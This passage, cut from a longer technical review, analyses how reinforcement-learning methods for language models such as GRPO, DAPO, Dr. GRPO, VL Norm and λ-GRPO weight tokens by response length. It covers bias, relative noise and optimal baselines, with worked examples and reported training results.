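Doubling the constant $K$ cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the direction of any update, so raw variance is a poor basis for comparing the rules. He et al. instead divide the standard deviation of the update by the size of the expected update. The table applies their formulas to question A, whose answers have 100, 300, 200 and 1,000 tokens, with $K = 2{,}000$. The last column is in units of $\sqrt{V}/\lVert\nabla J\rVert$.

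| Rule | Expected update, as a multiple of $\nabla J$ | Variance, as a multiple of $V$ | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | 0.00483 | 0.00121 | 7.2 |
| Token-mean | 0.00250 | 0.000625 | 10.0 |
| Constant divisor | 0.00050 | 0.000025 | 10.0 |

The sequence-mean rule has the largest variance but the lowest relative noise. The other two rules tie because, for given lengths, one update is a multiple of the other. In general the relative noise is

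$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}} \quad\text{for the sequence-mean rule and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}}{G} \quad\text{for the other two.}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first expression is never larger than the second, and they are equal only when all responses have the same length. In question A, matching the relative noise of the sequence-mean rule would take almost twice as many responses with the token-mean rule.

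The first column of numbers is calculated as if every rule's expected update pointed along $\nabla J$. This is generally false for the sequence-mean rule. When part of its expected update points in another direction, the calculation counts that error as signal and makes the rule look less noisy than it is.

### VL Norm

He and colleagues then ask which weights would minimise the noise. Their method, VL Norm, which they first called ΔL Normalization, treats the gradients $A_iS_i$ in a group as independent measurements of the same quantity, $\nabla J$, with different precision. It looks for token weights $c_i$ that solve

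$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_G}\ V\sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i\,c_i^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i = \frac{1}{M},$$

where $M$ is a constant, by default the maximum response length. The constraint keeps the expected update at $\nabla J/M$ if every measurement has mean $\nabla J$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $2VT_ic_i + \lambda = 0$, so each weight is proportional to $1/T_i$. Statisticians weight measurements of unequal precision in the same way, by the inverse of their variance.

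Long responses may also contain more to learn from, so the method has an adjustable exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} T_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the constant-divisor rule with $K = M$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the solution of the minimisation problem. For question A, the exponent has these effects:

| $\alpha$ | Token weight in the 100-token answer relative to the 1,000-token answer | Relative noise |
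|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.2 |

An exponent of 0.5 gives about four fifths of the possible noise reduction. Raising the exponent from 0.75 to 1 gives almost no further reduction, but nearly doubles the difference between token weights.

### In what sense VL Norm is unbiased

He et al. call their method unbiased for every $\alpha$ because the weights always add up to $1/M$. Since the weights depend on response length, this sum ensures unbiasedness only if a response's gradient has mean $\nabla J$ at each length separately. The policy gradient theorem guarantees that mean only over responses of all lengths together.

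The mean at each length follows from the identity $\mathbb{E}[f\,S] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f]$, with $f$ equal to $R-b$ for responses of length $L$ and zero for all others. Let $P_L$ be the probability that a response has length $L$, and $J_L$ the success rate among responses of that length. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,S \mid T=L] = \nabla J_L + (J_L-b)\,\nabla\log P_L.$$

The first term is the direction that improves answers of that length, and the second is the direction that makes that length more or less common. There is no reason to expect either term to be the same for all lengths, and the second is very unlikely to be, because making one length more common makes others rarer.

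*TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training language agents, illustrates the failure with a model that can give only two responses, of lengths 1 and 2. The longer one has probability $q$, both have reward 0, and the baseline is a fixed $b > 0$. The gradient is $b\,\nabla q/(1-q)$ for the short response and $-b\,\nabla q/q$ for the long one. These cancel when weighted by the responses' probabilities, which is correct because no change to the model can raise the reward. If the code divides each gradient by the response's length, $(b/2)\nabla q$ remains and the model learns to prefer the longer response. A group baseline would prevent this because it would be zero here, but a baseline taken from other questions would not.

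Question A shows what the weights do in a single group. With $M = 2{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1$, VL Norm gives these token weights:

| Answer | Length | Sequence-mean | VL Norm, $\alpha = 1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1/400 | 1/3,867 | 9.67 |
| Correct | 300 | 1/1,200 | 1/11,600 | 9.67 |
| Incorrect | 200 | 1/800 | 1/7,733 | 9.67 |
| Incorrect | 1,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/38,667 | 9.67 |

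The ratio is the same in every row, so the VL Norm update is the sequence-mean update divided by 9.67. The two updates have the same direction in every group. As the group grows, VL Norm's expected update approaches a positive multiple of the sequence-mean rule's expected update. In Schwab's three-answer example, VL Norm with $\alpha = 1$ and large groups therefore also lowers the success rate.

The remaining claim is about scale. VL Norm multiplies the sequence-mean update by the group's harmonic mean length divided by $M$, which is about 207/2,000 for question A. If all answers double in length, the sequence-mean rule halves every token weight, while VL Norm leaves the weights unchanged. He and colleagues criticise GRPO and DAPO as biased, but the practical harm they describe is also about scale, since updates shrink as responses grow longer.

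The correction can also help between questions. Question B has four answers of 100 tokens, so VL Norm gives each of its tokens a weight of 1/8,000, as the constant-divisor rule does. If answers differed in length only between questions, computing VL Norm weights separately for each question would reproduce the constant-divisor rule and avoid the sequence-mean rule's bias against questions with long answers. But the code printed in the paper computes the weights over all the samples it receives. If those samples come from several questions, VL Norm at $\alpha = 1$ gives a combined gradient in the same direction as the sequence-mean rule, differing only in scale.

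### Training results with VL Norm

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on CountDown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Each batch had 128 questions with 10 responses each. Responses could have up to 3,072 tokens, and they also trained the smaller model with a limit of 8,192. All methods except the original Dr. GRPO divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the first three columns below and the last differ only in the averaging rule. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over eight answers per problem. VL Norm used $\alpha = 1$ for CountDown and 0.75 for mathematics.

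| Task, model and token limit | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Constant divisor | Original Dr. GRPO | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3B, 3,072 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 | **84.7** |
| CountDown, 3B, 8,192 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | **89.8** |
| CountDown, 7B, 3,072 | **82.7** | 80.4 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 3,072 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.6 | **51.7** |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 50.3 | **51.0** |
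| Mathematics, 7B, 3,072 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 | **59.2** |

VL Norm has the highest accuracy in five of the six settings, but several of the margins are small. The results have no error bars, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems. Accuracy also depends on the exponent $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 50.6% on mathematics, slightly less than with the sequence-mean rule.

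The CountDown results partly fit the noise argument, because the sequence-mean rule beat the two noisier rules on both models. Responses in this task often ran past the token limit, and such responses dominate the gradient when all tokens have equal weight. Runs with the token-mean and constant-divisor rules also had sudden jumps in the randomness of the model's choices, often with drops in accuracy. The researchers saw no clear difference of this kind in mathematics.

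By the paper's own formula, VL Norm at $\alpha = 1$ has the same relative noise as the sequence-mean rule, so noise cannot explain why VL Norm beat it on CountDown with the smaller model. He et al. attribute the gap to the sequence-mean rule's shrinking updates, which fits their plots, where that rule falls behind only after about 300 steps. But if they used AdamW, it would have offset much of the shrinkage. The rest of the gap might come from the weighting between questions or from chance.

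The best-known result comes from adding VL Norm to DAPO on CountDown with the 3-billion-parameter model. DAPO with its usual token mean reached 86.6% accuracy at step 1,000, and the version with VL Norm reached the same accuracy at step 375. The researchers evaluated every 50 steps, so 375 is presumably an interpolation. The best accuracy with VL Norm was 91.3%. Both versions discarded uninformative questions and used DAPO's wider clipping range. Comparing VL Norm with a run of DAPO that used the sequence mean would have been more revealing.

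The paper also measures how steadily accuracy rose, by correlating test accuracy with the step number. VL Norm scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in all six settings. The other rules' scores do not follow the noise ranking. The token-mean rule rose more steadily than the sequence-mean rule in four settings, including all three on CountDown, although it should be noisier. On CountDown with the smaller model and the lower token limit, the token-mean rule scored 0.80 and the constant-divisor rule 0.13, although their relative noise should be equal. The score also falls when accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, so it is a crude measure of stability.

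### No weighting by length is both unbiased and neutral

A developer might want an unbiased update that also weights each response equally. Ding and colleagues, whom Schwab cites, address this combination under explicit assumptions about which policies the model can realise.

If a token's weight depends only on the response length $T$, the weighting cannot both give responses equal weight and keep the gradient unbiased. Equal response weights require a token weight proportional to $1/T$. Suppose that two correct answers to a question differ in length, and that the model can shift probability from one to the other without changing anything else. This shift doesn't change the success rate, so the true gradient has no component along it. But if the two answers have different token weights, their effective rewards differ, and the expected update shifts probability between them. An unbiased rule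 must therefore give both answers the same token weight, which makes their response weights unequal.

The argument holds only if correct answers (or incorrect ones) differ in length and the model is flexible enough to produce one in place of another. Under these conditions, an intermediate exponent splits the error between token weight and response weight without removing it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a tenfold difference in length produces a 3.2-fold difference in each.

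Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, propose avoiding the problem by comparing responses in pairs of equal length. They argue that correcting the loss is not enough, because responses of different lengths are not properly comparable. Within an equal-length pair, the sequence-mean, token-mean and constant-divisor rules all give the same gradient direction.

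However, if the pairs are ordinary samples that happen to have the same length $L$, comparing them amounts to using $J_L$ as the baseline. The second term in the formula for the mean gradient then vanishes, leaving only $\nabla J_L$. The model learns to answer better at each length but does not learn which length works best. If it solved a problem 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 20% of the time with 100, these comparisons would not train it to write the longer answer more often.

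### Length weights in GSPO and LUSPO

GSPO replaces PPO's probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the response. Its loss averages $s_i A_i$, with clipping, over the group. The formula contains no explicit division by length, but the exponent has the same effect. On the first update after sampling, the gradient of $s_i$ is $S_i/T_i$, so GSPO has the same token weight as the sequence-mean rule, $1/(G\,T_i)$.

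*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* proposes LUSPO, which multiplies each response's loss by its length to prevent the collapse in answer length under GSPO. The token weight on the first update becomes $1/G$, which matches the constant-divisor rule with $K = 1$. The paper reports that this eases the collapse and makes training steadier, both for ordinary models and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. By the noise formula above, the change raises the relative noise for question A from 7.2 to 10, so the steadier training must have another cause, such as removing the pressure toward short answers.

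LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio, which causes an error on later updates. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses with the same average change per token get the same ratio even if their lengths differ. In the earlier example, where every token became 0.1% more probable, the full ratio is about 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and would be 1.1 for 100, but $s_i$ is 1.001 for both. GSPO's ratio therefore corrects too weakly for the use of old samples, especially for long responses. ReSPO instead applies one fixed function to the full probability ratio at every length.

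### Learning the weights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, let training choose how to weight lengths. They start from the token-mean rule and multiply each response's token losses by a factor $f_i$. To calculate it, they standardise the lengths in the group and compress them into a number near 1,

$$h_i = 1 + \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{T_i - \bar T}{\sigma_T},$$

where $\bar T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. They raise $h_i$ to a power $\lambda$, apply a softmax across the group, and multiply by $G$ so that the factors average 1. At $\lambda = 0$ every factor is 1, as under the token-mean rule. A positive $\lambda$ favours long responses and a negative one short responses. The optimiser adjusts $\lambda$ along with the model, starting from zero.

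The weights differ little unless $\lambda$ is large in magnitude. For question A, $\lambda = -1$ gives weights of about 1.09 for the shortest answer and 0.84 for the longest, a ratio of 1.3. To reach the sequence-mean rule's ratio of 10, $\lambda$ would have to fall to about $-9$.

Another problem is that the optimiser adjusts $\lambda$ to reduce the training loss, which does not measure how well the model answers. In question A, moving weight away from the long incorrect answer lowers the loss without any change in the model. One step at the paper's learning rate of 0.1 would lower $\lambda$ by about 0.006 for this reason alone. The method therefore tends to favour lengths that are common among correct answers, but no derivation links this to higher expected reward.

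Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models for 160 steps on 8,523 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.9 | 36.5 | **37.8** |
| 3B | 42.8 | 42.6 | **43.8** |
| 7B | 51.8 | 51.9 | **53.5** |

The gain over the better of the two fixed rules is between 1.0 and 1.6 points, again without error bars, and it varies by benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model, λ-GRPO scored 58.8% on AMC competition problems, against 54.1% for the token-mean rule, but 75.8% on MATH500, against 77.8%. On the harder AIME competition, the sequence-mean rule did best at all three model sizes. The researchers left out Dr. GRPO because its averaging rule matches the token mean up to scale within each group, although the two can differ across a batch.

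### Changing the baseline instead of the divisor

A better baseline can reduce noise while all tokens keep equal weight. Under a constant divisor, the choice among independent baselines affects only the noise, so a developer can choose the one with the least variance. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, start from a known result:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}.$$

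This is an average reward in which responses with large scores count more. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same formula. In the yes-or-no example from the beginning, with $p = 0.9$, the scores are 0.1 for "yes" and $-0.9$ for "no", so $b^* = 0.1$. Both answers then contribute exactly 0.09 to the gradient estimate, so the noise disappears. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 had made the noise much worse.

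Computing $\lVert S\rVert^2$ for every response is expensive in a large model. Hao and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and have sizes drawn from the same distribution. The squared size of the score is then proportional to length, and the baseline becomes a length-weighted average of the rewards:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i T_i R_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

In question A, the correct answers contain 400 of the 1,600 tokens, so the baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and incorrect ones get $-0.25$. The sum of $A_i^2 T_i$, which measures the noise under this assumption, falls from 400 to 300. The advantages multiplied by length now sum to zero, since $0.75 \times 400 - 0.25 \times 1{,}200 = 0$. This baseline balances correct and incorrect tokens by changing the advantages, while the aggregation method of Huang and colleagues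 does so by changing the token weights.

The new advantages don't weaken the pressure on length. In the previous section's model, where training can change only the probability of ending an answer, question A pushes toward shorter answers equally strongly with either baseline if the current average length is 400.

Length is an imperfect substitute for the size of the score. In the yes-or-no example, both answers have one token, so the length-weighted baseline equals the mean reward and the noise stays. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and a formula based only on length does not account for this. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) adds that when training reuses old samples, the best baseline also depends on how much each response's probability has changed. For fresh samples with gradients of similar size, this baseline reduces to the ordinary group mean.

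Computing the length-weighted baseline from the whole group also introduces a small bias, because each response's own length and reward enter its baseline. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, but unlike the error from an ordinary group mean, it can change the direction of the expected gradient. Leaving each response out of its own baseline removes the error. For the 1,000-token answer to question A, the other three answers give a baseline of $400/600 \approx 0.67$.

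Under the sequence-mean rule, switching to the length-weighted baseline would change the average direction of the update even without this error.

Hao and colleagues compared their baseline with GRPO on a model they had first trained on long worked solutions. Both methods used each batch for a single update, with 256 questions, eight responses per question and up to 24,000 tokens per response. Accuracy with the new baseline was 95.3% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 95.1% for GRPO. On the 2024 AIME it was 68.5% against 68.0%, and on the 2025 AIME 50.0% against 50.2%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on the 2025 AIME was 85.3% against 81.3%, but the exam has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about one problem. GRPO also divided advantages by the standard deviation, so the baseline was not the only difference between the methods. In a separate experiment,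 switching from two updates per batch to one improved AIME accuracy by about two points, more than the new baseline did.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also uses a length-weighted baseline. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company has done so since SWE-1.6 and that the baseline significantly stabilises training. Cognition trained SWE-2 by reinforcement learning, starting from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty proportional to the cost of the run. Longer runs usually cost more, so length and reward are likely to be correlated even among successful runs, which makes a length-weighted baseline differ from the group mean.

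The baseline did not solve every problem with length. Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announced the next version, reported that swings in response length had often destabilised earlier training. The company changed its algorithms to control the length of runs directly, and credits this change with letting it train reliably on tasks that take from a few minutes to many hours.

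## What training runs have shown

The debate over averaging rules began with two experiments from March 2025. DAPO's switch to the token mean added one point of accuracy, while Dr. GRPO changed both the averaging rule and the normalisation of advantages. In later experiments that changed only the rule, weighting tokens equally sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes made little difference. In one experiment on tool use, it made a model's answers grow until almost half reached the token limit.

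### The DAPO and Dr. GRPO experiments

*DAPO* starts with the original GRPO on the Qwen2.5-32B model and adds its techniques one at a time. It measures accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

| Version | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 30% | |
| + leave truncated responses out of the loss | 36% | 6 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
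| + penalise very long responses gradually | 41% | 3 |
| + use the token-mean rule | 42% | 1 |
| + discard questions with uniform rewards | 50% | 8 |

The token mean produced the smallest gain, which could be due to chance. Each score comes from 960 answers. If the model solved every problem 42% of the time, scores from repeated sets of 960 answers would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Uneven difficulty makes this figure smaller, but variation between training runs adds further noise.

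The researchers kept the rule mainly because it held back the growth in response length and randomness that they blamed on the sequence mean.

The order of the additions also matters, because the reward already included a length penalty when the researchers introduced the token mean. This penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches 1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. It applies to the same overlong responses that the token mean should discourage, so the token mean might have produced a larger gain without it.

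Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics to compare the original GRPO with Dr. GRPO. At first, responses got longer as the reward rose under both methods. After the reward levelled off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five test benchmarks, the two methods reached similar accuracy, but incorrect responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

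A similar difference appeared with Llama-3.2-3B. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which an observer could mistake for the emergence of long reasoning. Length grew less under Dr. GRPO.

These results fit the length argument against the sequence-mean rule, but they can't confirm it because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. That second change affects how much weight hard questions with long answers get. In the VL Norm experiments, removing the standard-deviation division while keeping a constant divisor for the token losses changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.9 points.

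Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs. It averaged 51.4% over five benchmarks, against 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, the best comparable model in their table. The lead comes entirely from AIME, where the Dr. GRPO model solved 13 problems and PRIME-Zero solved 5 (16.7%). On the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero averaged about 56% and the Dr. GRPO model about 53%. The two models were also trained with different recipes, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the averaging rule.

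### Comparisons that change only the rule

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports experiments in which researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo trained two small models on DAPO's mathematics problems. They used the sequence mean in one run and the token mean in another, and kept the division by the standard deviation in both. Each batch had 64 questions with 16 responses each and was used for a single update, so stale samples had almost no effect.

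| | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | Pretraining only | Also trained on a stronger model's reasoning |
| Token limit | 8K | 16K |
| Training steps | 640 | 480 |
| Spread of lengths within a question | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Spread of average lengths between questions | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy with the sequence mean | Clearly lower than with the token mean | Similar to the token mean |

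The spread is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, measured over the first 10 steps. The two models differ greatly in how much length varies among answers to the same question, but hardly at all in how much it varies between questions. This suggests that the sequence mean did badly on the base model because of how it weights answers to the same question.

The length gap between correct and incorrect answers supports this. On the base model, the sequence mean left incorrect answers much longer than correct ones. DRPO, another method that averages over the tokens of each response, had the same gap and was also less accurate. On the distilled model, both methods worked about as well as the token mean.

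The researchers attribute the poor results to unstable updates caused by very unequal token weights. If response lengths follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of 1.10, a token in a response at the 10th percentile of length has about ten times the weight of a token in one at the 90th percentile. With a spread of 0.45, it has three times the weight.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the results. The formula behind VL Norm implies that the sequence mean has lower relative noise than the token mean, and that unequal lengths increase this advantage. The sequence mean's bias and its weak penalty on long wrong answers fit the results better, because both come from differences in length.

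The distilled model was most accurate at an intermediate answer length, which the researchers reached with a moderate length penalty. Without a penalty, its answers grew longer than that under either averaging rule. Its most common answer to a problem was then right at least as often as at the intermediate length, but its individual answers varied more. The base model was generally more accurate when its answers were longer, and each increase in the penalty made it less accurate.

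The same researchers also sampled 16 responses per question and trained only on the 8 shortest, which gives every token in the longer half a weight of zero. This method, called GFPO, should shorten answers, but both models ended up with longer answers than under DAPO. The researchers suspect that the models could no longer learn from their long incorrect responses. If so, a rule that gives these responses very little weight could lengthen answers for the same reason.

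*Part I* compares the sequence mean and the token mean on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version that had further training after pretraining. The token mean helped the base models but improved the aligned ones only a little. Each batch had 128 questions, with 8 responses to each of up to 8,192 tokens. The training sets each contained 5,000 mathematics problems, at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

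The result for the aligned models is weak evidence that the averaging rules are equally good. Further reinforcement learning raised these models' accuracy by only about 2% in the paper's baseline runs, so any advantage of a better rule would be hard to detect.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for diffusion language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*. These models start from fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps, in any order. The token mean gave slightly better results, faster learning and fewer sudden departures from the reference model. Both runs capped the size of the gradient.

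That experiment is unusual because its loss counts only tokens to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2, or about 13% of each response. In a 256-token response, that leaves about 34 tokens. If another response kept only 5, the sequence mean would give each of them almost seven times the weight of a token in the first response. Such small divisors could cause sudden jumps even when the full responses have the same length.

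### A tool-using model with one answer per question

The clearest result in favour of the sequence mean comes from *FlashREINFORCE*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026). It presents a method for training agents, whose tasks can take very different amounts of time. A group method must wait for the slowest response in each group, whereas FlashREINFORCE samples only one response per question and uses the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Generation continues during training, so some responses come from a version of the model that is several updates old.

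Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. They used the sequence mean for the first 900 updates, then continued from that checkpoint with each averaging rule for about 150 more.

| | At the switch | Sequence mean | Token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.430 | 0.477 | 0.403 |
| Average length in tokens | 2,573 | 2,518 | 3,947 |
| Tool calls per response | 3.87 | 4.01 | 2.18 |
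| Responses at the token limit | 18.8% | 17.2% | 45.3% |

With the token mean, the reward fell only slightly, but length rose by half and tool calls fell by almost half. The researchers judged that the run was no longer trainable.

They trace the failure to the combination of the token mean with a batch-wide baseline. Suppose a batch contains four responses of 1,000 tokens to hard questions, one of them correct, and four responses of 100 tokens to easy questions, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.5. Multiplying each advantage by the response's length and adding up gives

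$$0.5\,(1{,}000 + 300) - 0.5\,(3{,}000 + 100) = -900.$$

Dividing by the 4,400 tokens in the batch gives $-0.20$, so the negative side of the update outweighs the positive side. The sequence mean gives zero.

A group baseline can prevent the problem. If the four long responses all answered one question and the four short ones another, each group's advantages would add up to zero, and so would the length-weighted advantages, because all lengths within a group are equal here. The token mean can therefore work well in group methods and fail with a batch-wide baseline. *Part I* recommends using the group mean with the token mean. Hu and colleagues note that earlier work had found batch-wide baselines unstable, and report that such a baseline trains stably with the sequence mean.

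The failure occurs because each update contains only one response per question, so it can lower the probability of nearly everything the model wrote for a hard question. Bias in the expected gradient is not the cause, since the token mean is almost unbiased when 128 fresh responses share one divisor.

Surprisingly, equal token weights lengthened answers here. If training changed only the probability of ending an answer, equal weights would shorten answers when incorrect ones are longer. But training also affects all the other tokens, where a surplus of negative updates can make the text more random, as *EviRover* warned for tool-using models. A model whose text becomes more random may call its tool less and fail to reach an answer.

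The method trains on some stale responses and its loss has no PPO-style clipping, which could make the failure worse than it would be elsewhere. The experiment also has only one run per averaging rule, and the researchers had developed the rest of the recipe around the sequence mean.

### Base models, length spread and truncated answers

The comparisons on mathematics and tool use form a pattern. The table includes the runs by Huang and colleagues but omits Balanced Aggregation, the method they proposed.

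| Starting model | Training beyond pretraining | Task | Better rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base and 8B-Base | No | Mathematics | Token mean | *Part I* |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | No | Mathematics | Token mean | *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | Mostly mathematics | Token mean, slightly | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B | Yes | Mathematics | Little difference | *Part I* |
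| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | Mathematics | Little difference | *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | Mostly mathematics | Sequence mean, slightly | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | Mathematics with a tool | Sequence mean | Hu and colleagues |

The token mean did better with models fresh from pretraining. With models that had further training, the rules tied or the sequence mean did better. A plausible reason is that answer lengths vary more in models fresh from pretraining. Such a model has no consistent way of answering, so it may solve a problem in a few lines on one attempt and run to the length limit on the next. The sequence mean then gives very unequal weights to the tokens in the two answers. After further training, answers to the same question become more similar in length, and the choice of rule matters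 less.

Variation in response length cannot explain all the results. In the VL Norm experiments on CountDown, the sequence mean beat the token mean even though lengths must have varied widely, since many responses ran past the limit. In the tool-use experiment, almost a fifth of the responses were already at the limit before the switch. Giving such long failures some weight helps to suppress them, but when they make up most of the tokens, the model may mainly learn what to avoid.

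On this reading, the token mean works best when lengths vary but truncation is rare. None of these studies tested this directly by changing the spread of lengths or the share of truncated answers while keeping the model fixed. The models in the table also differ in initial skill, token limit and training data, any of which could produce the same pattern.

### Problems with the comparisons

Most studies ran each averaging rule once per setting, and many of the differences between rules are small enough to be chance. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues repeatedly tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 AIME problems during its training, with 32 answers per problem. Its accuracy typically changed by about 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, which is at least as large as many of the gaps between averaging rules. A study that reports each run's best checkpoint also selects for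 chance increases in accuracy.

Whole runs can also fail by chance. While testing a length penalty, the Tokyo researchers saw one run collapse, but it finished normally when they restarted it from scratch with identical settings. *DAPO* likewise warns that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences in outcome. A single collapsed run is therefore weak evidence against an averaging rule unless the collapse happens again.

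Some comparisons rely on the reward during training, which is a poor substitute for test accuracy. In the DAPO runs, the final training reward often correlated little with accuracy on held-out problems.

Another problem is that *DAPO*, *Part I* and the Tokyo study each list a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for all their runs. Part of any difference between the rules may disappear if each has its own tuned learning rate. AdamW cancels a constant difference in gradient size between two rules, but not a difference in relative noise. When noise makes up most of the gradient, AdamW adjusts the size of its steps to the noise, so at the same learning rate the rule with less relative noise moves further along its expected gradient. For question A, the relative noise was 7.2 for the sequence mean and 10 for the token mean, so the sequence mean would move about 40% further.

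The number of updates per batch can matter as much as the averaging rule. The Tokyo researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with batches of 512 questions split into updates of 32. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, which they suspect was partly due to a growing mismatch between the probabilities calculated by the generation and training programs. When they used each batch of 64 questions for a single update, answers grew longer throughout training and accuracy stayed stable. In a comparison of two averaging rules, answers could therefore grow or shrink depending on the number of updates per batch.

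A low token limit caps the differences in length between answers, and so the differences between the averaging rules. It also cuts off some answers that would have been correct. Researchers may count these truncated answers as wrong, leave them out of the loss or reduce their reward gradually. In the DAPO experiment, leaving them out gained six points, compared with one point for the token mean. *Part I* finds that leaving them out helps with short and medium-length reasoning but has limited benefits for very long reasoning. Two studies of the same averaging rules can easily disagree because they handle truncated answers differently.

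Short runs can miss failures that appear later in training. Hu and colleagues tested a variant of their method that dropped individual tokens whose probabilities had shifted too far, instead of whole responses. It reached 51.9% on a set of AMC competition problems, then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237. Most of the averaging comparisons ended well before that point. The tool-use test covered about 150 updates after the switch, and the Tokyo study stopped at 480 and 640 updates.

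Most comparisons used Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues show why results with these models may not carry over to others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt format used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning that starts from such a format first restores an ability the model already had. An averaging rule that speeds up this recovery may not be the best one for teaching a model something new.

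### Rules chosen for recent models

Developers of recent models have not settled on one averaging rule, and their reasons reflect their training setups. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about one trillion parameters. Cursor follows Dr. GRPO in not dividing the loss by response length, because doing so introduces a length bias.

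Cursor also removes the division by the standard deviation, because dividing can magnify minor differences when a reward has several components. Composer's reward covers coding style, communication and tool use as well as correctness. Suppose all responses in a group solve the task, but half score 1.01 and half 1.00 because of a detail of style. The standard deviation is 0.005, so division turns the advantages into 1 and $-1$, the same as if half of the responses had failed.

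Composer's reward also includes a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points and the next 5 units also cost 2. Extra effort therefore costs more on an easy task than on a long one. With such a penalty in the reward, the length of Composer's responses cannot show what the choice of averaging rule did.

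NVIDIA's researchers chose the sequence mean for FlashREINFORCE to limit the influence of long failed responses. They used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450 updates, on responses about eight updates old. DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses the sequence mean.

Token averages remain in use as well, for example in *Learning When to Think* and in the training recipe of Khatri and colleagues.

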